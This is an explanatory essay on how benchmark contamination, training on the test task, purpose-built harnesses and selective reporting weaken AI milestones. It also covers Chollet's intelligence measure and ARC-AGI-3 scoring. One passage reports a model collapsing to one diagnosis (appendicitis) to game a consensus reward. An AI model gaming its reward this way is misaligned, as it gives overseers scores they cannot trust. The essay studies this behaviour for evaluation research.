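# Designing AI milestones that bar task-specific engineering

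## What does an AI milestone show, and how does preparing for it spoil the evidence?

An AI milestone is an achievement chosen in advance as evidence of how capable, or how general, AI systems have become. Beating the world chess champion was one for decades. Others include passing a professional exam, driving a car in ordinary traffic, and solving a set of puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Researchers build milestones into benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule), sponsors offer prizes for reaching them, and forecasters bet on when they will be reached. The achievement itself is often of little use, since few people need a machine to take a school exam. People want to know what else a machine that passes the exam can do, and that depends a good deal on how its developers got it to pass.

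Some people want milestones to serve as warnings. In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. He suggested human-level driving and an AI doctor able to do the whole job, in an article that *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints with a critic's comments. He left out victories at Go and poker because, he argued, people had framed those problems and designed the solutions, so applying a success to the next task took years of further work. The critic agreed about games but objected that if the milestones are reached only when human-level AI is close, little time remains to prepare. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) turned the idea into a method in which experts propose milestones and jointly draw a graph of how the milestones depend on one another.

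Go and chess are poor milestones for AI, however difficult they are, because a program can play them well without a general ability to learn. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability to learn, and could have learned much else the same way. A chess program may owe its skill to rules that engineers wrote, or to more practice games than a person could play in a lifetime. Chollet writes that developers with unlimited data can "buy" skill. Intelligence tests for people rest on a similar assumption, that the test-taker has not practised. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved the geometric puzzles found in such tests, but its programmer had first worked out the abstract form of the puzzles and written the solution into the code.

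Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability behind it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. The gap between score and ability is easy to overlook because researchers often report a benchmark result as if it were the general capability, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Task-specific engineering, which means training, data or hand-built software aimed at one test, widens this gap by raising the score without a matching gain on other tasks.

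### Where preparation gets in

Developers build a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful strategies more likely. Developers then surround the finished model with a harness, software that gives it a task, keeps its memory and passes on its actions.

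Pretraining data can include the test itself. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of programming ability. It consists of 500 repair jobs from public software projects. The model writes a fix for each, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to get three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reveal what they had memorized about these jobs. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some jobs. In one job, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter, and included it in its fix.

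Developers can search their training data for test questions and delete them, but a search for exact strings misses paraphrased test items, near-duplicates, and datasets derived from a benchmark (*BAITBENCH*, 2026). A developer who repeatedly queries the same hidden test set also learns about it from the scores, even without seeing the items.

Reinforcement learning is open to a subtler kind of preparation, because somebody has to choose the tasks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the lab SSI, made this point to Dwarkesh Patel in the 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. Pretraining teams didn't have to choose which data to use, because they used all of it. In reinforcement learning, teams want good scores on release day and so, Sutskever believes, "take inspiration from the evals", mostly without meaning to. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming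 for 10,000 hours. Most people would expect a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours to have a better career.

This was partly hearsay about other companies, but there is also a visible market for training tasks. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the trade for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that specialised firms sell tasks to the labs, typically for $200 to $2,000 each. Some are bug-fixing jobs in the style of SWE-bench Verified, and one company has offered bounties for training environments based on prominent benchmarks. Where a program can check the answers, developers may not need to buy tasks at all. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can ask a model for new tasks resembling the test, have it solve them, check the solutions, train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat the process, for millions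 of tasks if necessary.

Practice of this sort can raise scores substantially. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) took language models from before November 2023 and gave them one round of extra training on questions like those in two well-known tests. Accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by about 22 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Benchmarks can also influence pretraining. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining data partly by comparing benchmark results for different mixes, so the tests shaped the models even where the data contained no test items.

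Developers can prepare a system for a task through its harness, without any training. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions. Its organisers hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at three of the games, then ran the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The model was the same throughout, so the 97-point gain came from strategy that people had written into the harness, and that strategy did not help in the other game.

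Selection needs no targeted training either. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Every score contains some luck, and the best of 27 contains a lot of it. (Several of the authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and felt short-changed there, though the argument about selection does not depend on that.)

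### What a pass is worth

To see how much harm this does, consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose a system is either general, meaning it can do most of what the milestone stands for, or narrow. Before the test, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is general. A general system has an 80% chance of passing, and a narrow one has a 10% chance. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 are general and 160 of those pass, while 800 are narrow and 80 of those pass. Two-thirds of the passes come from general systems, so a pass raises the observer's estimate from 20% to 67%.

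Now let developers target the test, and suppose that this lets narrow systems pass with probability 0.6. There are 480 narrow passes beside the 160 general ones, and a pass lifts the estimate only to 25%. Nothing about the test or the score has changed. What the observer learns depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, which was eight to one and is now four to three. (If general systems also gain from targeting, and pass 95% of the time, the estimate still reaches only 28%.)

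The obvious remedy is a rule against targeting. Suppose the rule is perfectly worded and half of all developers obey it. Narrow systems then pass at a rate of 0.35, halfway between 0.1 and 0.6, and a pass raises the estimate to about 36%.

| Developers who obey the ban | Narrow systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is general |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 67% |
| Four in five | 20% | 50% |
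| Half | 35% | 36% |
| None | 60% | 25% |

If only half the developers obey the ban, it restores only about a quarter of what it was meant to, because the half who break it account for 320 of the 440 passes. Enforcement therefore matters as much as wording. An observer who could tell afterwards which developers had complied would be back at 67% for those developers and 25% for the rest, so a reliable check is useful even if it deters nobody.

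Repeated attempts weaken the evidence in a similar way. If a narrow system passes one time in ten, and a developer enters ten versions that pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same things, so this figure overstates the effect. Still, a rule that bans targeted training but doesn't limit entries gives a developer a much better chance of passing by luck.

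### Conditions that are too strict

A milestone's conditions can be too strict. Suppose they are so strict that general systems pass only one time in ten and narrow ones one time in a hundred. A pass would be strong evidence, but passes would be rare, and nine in ten general systems would go unnoticed. A failure would lower the observer's estimate only from 20% to 19%, whereas failing the original test lowered it to 5%.

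Something like this happened in coding, where OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and judged that 59.4% had material flaws. The most common flaw was a hidden test that required a detail the description did not mention, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct work. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably, but the flawed tasks still number about 80. When a fair attempt cannot pass, the systems that do pass will tend to be those trained on the answer, so a pass suggests preparation rather than ability. OpenAI did find that training on a problem made a model more likely to solve it.

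OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken too. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that an incomplete fix could pass, so scores could be too low or too high. Milder versions of the problem are common. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a special format, so a model can fail on format even when its answer is correct. They suggest testing the format separately and allowing retries.

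A condition can also be reasonable but impossible to confirm. For example, a bet might pay only if nothing in the training data resembled the test. If the developer keeps its data secret, no one can establish that the condition holds. A general system and a narrow one will then both fail to win the bet, so the observer's estimate stays at 20% in either case.

### Three places to put a condition

A milestone's writers can place conditions on the test, on the system, or on how compliance is checked. Conditions on the test include keeping the items private, drawing them from unpublished kinds of task, and scoring how quickly a system learns. These make preparation less useful, which in the example means lowering the 0.6, whether or not developers are honest. Conditions on the system can ban training on lookalike tasks and purpose-built harnesses, and can limit computing power and the number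 of entries. These are meant to reduce how many developers prepare at all. Conditions on checking specify who runs the test, what the developer must disclose, and what happens when evidence is missing.

An organiser can keep a test private largely on its own. But a ban on training with lookalike tasks applies to the company, and outsiders do not see the company's training data. Unless someone checks compliance, the observer in the example knows only that the right figure is between 25% and 67%.

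## Which preparation counts as task-specific, and could it be equalised instead of banned?

A condition against task-specific engineering has to specify which preparation it forbids. It can't forbid all preparation, because a system that has learned nothing can't do anything. One way to decide which to forbid is to ask what in the test is new, and to whom. Chollet defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before, and distinguishes two versions of it.

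System-centric generalization covers situations that the system itself has not encountered, while developer-aware generalization covers only those that are also new to the people who built it. Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs and writes fixed rules for telling the animals apart. Those photographs are new in the system-centric sense, because the finished program has never processed them, but not in the developer-aware sense, because the engineer used them to write the rules. ANALOGY's geometric puzzles were likewise new to the program but familiar to its programmer. A milestone intended as evidence of general ability therefore needs to test developer-aware generalization.

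How far a system generalizes is a separate matter, for which Chollet describes four degrees.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Chollet's examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that involve no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible position |
| Local | New cases of a known task, after many examples of it | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
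| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee | A robot that can enter any kitchen and make coffee |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

A test of local generalization still measures only local generalization when more items are added. Some benchmarks for game-playing programs, such as CoinRun, reserve some levels of the game for testing. Chollet counts success on these levels as local generalization, because they are further samples from a game that developers already know. Collections of different tasks have a similar flaw if the list of tasks is public, since developers can prepare for each one.

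The ARC Prize Foundation turned the developer-aware idea into rules for its benchmark of small games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two forms of overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of particular material instead of something that applies more widely. In task-specific overfitting, the builders know the games the system will be tested on. To demonstrate this, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. In domain-specific overfitting, the builders aim at games of this kind, for example by training on many synthetic lookalikes or by writing game strategies into a harness. Both count as task-specific engineering. Keeping the test games private stops the replay program from working, but a developer can still make lookalikes from the public examples. The Foundation therefore tries to report scores only for general-purpose models that nobody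 has specially prepared. It compares such a model to a person who walks into its testing centre knowing nothing about the games.

### Contamination and training on the test task

Writers on language models make a related distinction between contamination and training on the test task. Contamination means that the training data include a test's own questions or answers, exact or paraphrased. Training on the test task means using similar material without the actual items. Researchers agree that contamination is wrong, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who introduced the term "training on the test task", say that training of this second kind is not malpractice. People want chatbots to answer questions, so it makes sense to train them on questions and answers, even though many tests consist of these too.

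*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the newer terms "benchleaking" for contamination and "benchmaxxing" for optimising towards a benchmark without using its test items, and links each to different evidence. If a model writes out complete test items that were not in its input, those items were in its training data, which is benchleaking. If it scores well on the benchmark but poorly on altered or newly written versions, benchmaxxing is the more likely explanation.

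A developer can check carefully for contamination and still train a model on the type of task being tested. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 tasks for training models to work at a computer's command line. Its developers compared each task with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact overlaps, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Some of those benchmarks, the Terminal-Bench series, also consist of command-line work. The check can catch copied questions, but it doesn't prevent training on the same kind of work that the benchmarks test.

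Developers can train on the test task without writing practice questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes how to score pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. A small classifier learns to recognise high-scoring documents, and the developers keep the best-matching 10% of the text.

To find out how much practice of this kind affects scores, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining only. The smallest had 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the largest 70 billion. The researchers split the models at November 2023, because technical reports from late 2023 onward begin to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer material into pretraining. Models trained with more computing power also score higher, so the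 comparison had to allow for that. They fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is the computing power used in pretraining. Accuracy stays at r, the level of random guessing, until log C reaches the threshold c, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The researchers were interested in θ, the newer models' average lead over older ones trained with the same computing power.

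That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, training them further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models gained much more from the extra training, as expected if the newer ones had already had plenty of similar training.

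Heavy fine-tuning could in principle remove real differences in ability along with differences in practice, but it didn't remove all of them, since models trained with more computing power still scored higher afterwards. The researchers also tested the method on gaps they had created by giving older models extra practice. After they fine-tuned both the practised and unpractised copies, the practised copies' leads shrank to 0.6 points.

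Contamination could have produced the original gap too, so the researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense). In both, the model's answer is normally the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorized questions are a poor explanation for the lead. Switching MMLU to the continuation format cut the newer models' lead to less than a point, which suggests they had become better at multiple-choice tests and did not necessarily know more.

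A little practice on a task can make a milestone appear to be reached much earlier. On MMLU, the older models scored close to guessing until pretraining used roughly 10²² arithmetic operations. After 64,000 practice examples, models began to beat chance with about a twentieth of that pretraining computation.

### Hard cases

A model might be trained on millions of software bugs and tested on bugs reported afterwards. Each test bug is new to both the model and its developers, so there is no contamination. But the developers planned for bug-fixing, so a good score shows local generalization. That training is acceptable if the milestone is meant to measure the ability to fix bugs. Chollet accepts skill at a task as the right measure when the task itself is the goal. But the training makes a pass much weaker evidence of general problem-solving, if that is what the milestone is meant to measure.

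The model may not even be as good at fixing bugs as its score suggests. MaxxBench, a test by Lo and Lo, takes 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE and changes the requirements or the starting code, updating the hidden tests to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models kept more than four-fifths of their original score, so most of their skill carried over to the altered tasks. The changes may also have made some tasks harder, in which case familiarity with the originals would explain only part of the 13-to-16-point drop.

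Whether training on thousands of video games counts as task-specific preparation for another game depends on how new that game is. The ARC Prize Foundation's designers use a rough test to compare their own games. If a single program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too alike. Someone with a full list of the training games could compare them with the test game in the same way, to see whether the model had trained on a wide variety of games or practised on ones much like the test. Even if the model passed on a thoroughly new game, its ability might not extend beyond games.

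Memory software is harder to classify. A program that keeps notes for a model may raise the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 and also help it with a long legal document. If the program helps about as much with both, it isn't task-specific, even if someone wrote it with the test in mind. But the Foundation leaves all outside harnesses off its official leaderboard, because it expects the most general ideas to end up inside models. Chain-of-thought (having a model write out intermediate steps) began as an outside addition to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. A ban on outside harnesses is simple to apply, but the same software becomes acceptable once the model's developer puts it behind its own interface.

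A student who crams from past papers is doing much the same as the model trained on bugs. Examiners tolerate cramming because everyone can do it and because a few weeks of it only slightly inflates a student's result. But a student might work through a few hundred questions, while a model can train on millions, so this kind of practice could account for most of the model's score.

### Is there a line at all?

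These cases invite the objection that task-specific preparation can't be separated from any other kind, and that critics use the label only for training they dislike. Every ability comes from some earlier preparation. People have evolution, upbringing and school, and a language model has pretraining text that covers most of what people write about. Psychologists who study animals already deal with this problem. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which describes a virtual arena for testing AI systems in the style of animal psychology, notes that a researcher must consider an animal's evolutionary history, earlier training and familiarity with the apparatus before interpreting a success.

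The objection rules out a sharp line, but preparation can still be more or less task-specific, depending on how much it also improves performance on other tasks. To measure this, one could test a system before and after the preparation and divide its average gain on other tasks by its gain on the milestone's test. If the test score rises by 20 points, an average gain of 15 points on other tasks gives a ratio of 0.75, and a gain of 1 point gives 0.05. The harness that added 97 points in one ARC-AGI-3 game and nothing in another has a ratio of zero for that pair. A milestone can allow preparation with a high ratio, because the test score then rises along with wider ability.

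Much depends on which other tasks are used for comparison. Practice with multiple-choice questions appears to carry over well to other multiple-choice tests, but hardly at all to the same questions in another format. The comparison tasks therefore need to differ from the test in format as well as content. They also need to be chosen before anyone attempts the milestone and kept from developers, who might otherwise train for them too.

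Outsiders rarely have a version of the system from before the preparation. With a closed model, they can only compare its score on the test with its scores on other tasks, as MaxxBench does. A lower score on another task may just mean that the task is harder.

### Preparing every model equally

If nobody can stop developers from preparing, an organiser could give every model the same preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend this. They suspect that banning training on the test task would be futile, since methods for detecting what a model has trained on work only partially. They compare their proposal to what happened after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, but the organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train.

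FOMO25, a competition between AI models for interpreting brain scans, let each team adapt its model to the tasks in its own way. This made the competition more like real use, but *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) acknowledges that differences in the results may reflect engineering effort and computing resources as well as the quality of the models. Equal preparation is supposed to solve this problem.

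Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models equal preparation for 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training questions, going through the questions five times at each of three training speeds. For each model and benchmark, they tested only the version that did best on a separate set of questions, for a total of 1,464 fine-tuned models.

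They tested whether different benchmarks would then agree about which models are better. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 without preparation and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs without preparation and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The τ between the two mathematics benchmarks, which one might have expected to agree from the start, rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

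Agreement doesn't prove that the rankings are right, because the benchmarks could all be measuring the same wrong thing. After equal preparation, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models pretrained with more computing power scored higher on it. That factor could be general ability, or something narrower such as the capacity to absorb a training set. Zhang and colleagues had also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning didn't create the agreement. Base models that were better at predicting recent text before any fine-tuning also tended to rank higher on the benchmarks after it, with an average τ of 0.78.

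Someone must also choose the training questions, and that choice can affect scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned copies of a small mathematical model, each on 1,000 examples from one of four datasets. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset. An organiser's choice of questions could therefore unintentionally favour some models.

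Their alternative needs no training set. It first trains the model by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, which teaches the model the expected form of a solution. It then trains the model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model attempts each question 32 times, and training rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer. The first step can be essential. On a set of clinical cases, a model trained without it ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because identical answers earn the reward whether or not they are correct.

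Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematical models, and to versions that various teams had trained further to improve their reasoning. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the further-trained versions had led the base model by 27 points on average, and equal preparation almost eliminated the lead. Models that had learned from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. Differences in test conditions may explain part of the change, because the scores before preparation came mostly from the teams' own papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones themselves. Models that practised on half of MATH500 did almost as well on the other half, so the practice does not seem to have simply fitted them to particular questions.

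The method is faster than ordinary fine-tuning. For one small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as plain testing, while fine-tuning took about 32 times as long. It does not suit programming, where agreement between attempts is a poor guide to correctness, and Wang and Heckel have not yet tried it on tasks that need many steps of interaction.

Equal preparation is harder to use for a milestone than for a ranking of open models. The organiser needs either the model's weights or a service that lets outsiders fine-tune it, and some commercial developers do not readily offer such access. Zhang and colleagues reasonably blame the developers, but the organiser still cannot prepare some of the models that people most want to test. Zhang and colleagues' own experiments only used models with up to 14 billion parameters. Training a model on the test questions through a developer's service would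 also mean sending a private test to the developer's servers.

Even with full access, equal preparation measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, meaning what it can do after adaptation, rather than what it can do without preparation. Potential may be more useful to know if a milestone is about which jobs AI will soon do, since companies will adapt models to any task that is worth the money. Testing without preparation can also be unfair to a model that does badly only because the format is unfamiliar. Gemma-3-1B, a small model, scored 21.9% on Wang and Heckel's clinical cases before preparation, which is worse than random guessing, and 42.3% afterwards. But some milestones are meant to show that a system can handle a task nobody prepared it for, and a score obtained after preparation can't show that.

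In the previous section's invented example, when targeting helped general systems as well as narrow ones, a pass raised the observer's estimate only from 20% to 28%. If an organiser prepared every system to that level, developers would no longer gain much from preparing in secret, but the observer would learn just as little from a pass.

A small, fixed amount of preparation would be more informative, because a narrow system would have less chance to learn the task from it. Some bets allow something similar by setting a limited budget for engineering. But equalising preparation cancels out earlier practice only if every model gets enough of it, which is why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues specify a "sufficient" amount. If a developer has secretly trained a model on a million similar tasks, giving every model another hundred will leave that developer far ahead.

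## How does Chollet's criterion score learning instead of skill?

A model trained on a million tasks like those in a skill test will probably score high on it. Chollet proposes to count that training against the model. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for the built-in knowledge and experience it uses. Two systems that play a game equally well can therefore differ widely in intelligence if one needed far more knowledge or experience to reach that level.

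### From skill to learning

Performance at a fixed task depends on a system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and its ability to generalize. Chollet argues that enough priors or experience can make up for almost no ability to generalize. His example is a program that plays a video game using a table that pairs situations with good moves. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and copies its move. With unlimited recordings of play, its makers can extend the table until almost every situation has a close match, and the program will play well. It generalizes no better than before, because it still only copies the nearest entry.

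OpenAI Five, a system for the team battle game Dota 2, had a similar weakness. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies that beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet separates a skill from the process that produces it. When an engineer programs the solution to a puzzle, as ANALOGY's programmer did, only the engineer can then solve a different kind of puzzle. Chollet calls a fixed program that handles one task a "skill program" and whatever produces such programs an "intelligent system". When a neural network learns a game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. A test of intelligence should measure how well a system produces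 skill programs for tasks that it and its developers did not know in advance.

If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more efficient learner. The measure has to account for differences in starting knowledge and amount of practice. It also has to account for how much the test differs from the practice, because a system can pass a test that only repeats its practice cases without adapting.

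The last premise is that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Human abilities are specialised too. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. Chollet therefore restricts his measure to tasks that matter to people.

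One can accept most of Chollet's argument without accepting his definition of intelligence. The logician Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of it, which is all a milestone requires.

### The formula

Chollet defines his measure using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string s. H(s given t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s from the input t, so it is small if t already contains most of s. Since a program is a string, these lengths can also be used to measure how much one program helps in writing another.

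For each task, the evaluator sets a skill level θ that counts as solving it. Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches this level. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

where the sum runs over the curricula C that bring the system to level θ.

| Term | Meaning | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tasks in the average | Tasks of some value that the system can learn to solve |
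| ω | The value of solving a task | The evaluator's choice |
| C, curriculum | The sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training | Occurs with probability p(C) |
| P, priors | The share of the solution that the system holds at the start | [H(Sol) − H(Sol given starting system)] / H(Sol) |
| E, experience | Relevant new information, added up over the steps of training | Σ [H(Sol given system) − H(Sol given system and new data)] / H(Sol) |
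| GD, generalization difficulty | The share of the solution still missing after the starting system and the training cases have contributed | H(Sol given TrainSol and starting system) / H(Sol) |

TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. Chollet uses three points on a line to show why it may fail in the test. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and must then label −0.1, which is "true". The shortest rules that fit the first two points include "true if above zero", which gets the third point wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. (Chollet's prose describes generalization difficulty as the share of the solution that TrainSol explains, but his equation gives the share it leaves unexplained. The equation fits his argument, since he calls a task difficult when the test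 requires very different behaviour from training.)

Experience includes only information that is relevant to the solution and new to the system, so random noise in the training data doesn't add to it. If a fast learner absorbs everything it needs in the first 10 steps of a 100-step course, the remaining 90 add nothing to its experience, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them.

The sum over curricula (the courses of training a system might go through) lowers the score of an unreliable learner. If only half of the curricula, weighted by probability, bring a system to the required level, the p(C) terms add up to 0.5.

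When a language model is given a new task, P includes any knowledge in its weights from earlier training that helps it solve that task. P measures only this helpful knowledge, so a large model isn't penalised merely for knowing a lot. Knowing French, for example, adds almost nothing to P for a puzzle about coloured shapes.

### Equal skill, unequal help

Suppose that the shortest solution to a new game is 1,000 bits long and two systems both learn to play at the required level. The newcomer starts with 100 bits of the solution and gets another 300 from practice. The veteran has trained on similar games, so it starts with 800 bits and needs only 100 from practice. In each case, the system has to work out the remaining bits by generalizing. Setting ω and θ to 1, and supposing that both systems always succeed, the formula gives:

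| | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Veteran | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

A test of skill would rank the two systems equally. A test of practice needed would rank the veteran first, because it needed a third as much as the newcomer. Chollet's formula gives the newcomer a score 13.5 times as high as the veteran's. Prior knowledge lowers the veteran's score in two ways, by raising P and by leaving less of the solution to find.

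Chollet accepts that fully quantifying a system's priors is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. The systems should face the same tasks and reach the same level of skill, and the one that needs less experience to do so counts as more intelligent. He adds that a benchmark should list the priors it assumes and be impossible to practise for beforehand.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

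The original ARC test of 2019 limited the test-taker's experience by giving only a few examples of each puzzle, but it scored each answer only as right or wrong. Chollet thought this too coarse and suggested an interactive test in which the test-taker would ask for new cases, propose answers and receive feedback until it could answer reliably. Its score would depend on how much feedback it needed.

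ARC-AGI-3's games without instructions work in a similar way. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions the player needs to complete each level compared with people who are also playing for the first time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as a move that affects the game, so reasoning and using software tools between moves don't count. Exploratory actions count as much as those that carry out a plan.

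If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, then *ARC-AGI-3* gives the level score as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

and an unfinished level scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, because early levels are easy and an agent may finish them by luck. A cap also limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the average over all games.

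In a hypothetical five-level game, the human baseline is 10 actions per level. (Real games have at least six levels.) An agent completes the first four levels in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions and fails the fifth.

| Level and weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

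The last column adds up to 2.5. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 16.7%. This is below the cap of 10/15, or 66.7%, so the cap doesn't change the score. The cap would matter if the agent had completed the first four levels in 8 actions each, because its efficiency bonus would otherwise raise its score above 66.7% despite the missing level.

*ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent about the size of that bonus. Its equation squares the 1.15, so a level can score up to 132%, but its text and the current scoring page give a maximum of 115%. This affects how much one slow level lowers the game score. An agent that takes 8 actions on each of the first four levels can score 100% for the game with up to 16 actions on the fifth under the equation, but only up to 11 under the text.

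### Who counts as the human?

The baseline has changed since the benchmark launched in March 2026. The news site The Decoder reported that it was at first the second-best of ten first-time players, with the best player left out as a possible outlier. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), on 14 April the baseline became the median player on each level, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach however well a person played afterwards. Under the old limit, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still have scored below 100%. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

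The Foundation's documents describe the new baseline in slightly different ways. The scoring page and *ARC-AGI-3* use the "upper median", which is the higher of the two middle action counts when the number of players is even and the same as the ordinary median when it is odd. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, describes the baseline only as the median action count among players who completed the level. Suppose four people complete a level in 8, 10, 14 and 20 actions. The upper median is 14, the ordinary median is 12, and the original second-best rule gives 10. An agent that takes 14 actions scores 100% against the upper median, 73% against the ordinary median and 51% under the second-best rule.

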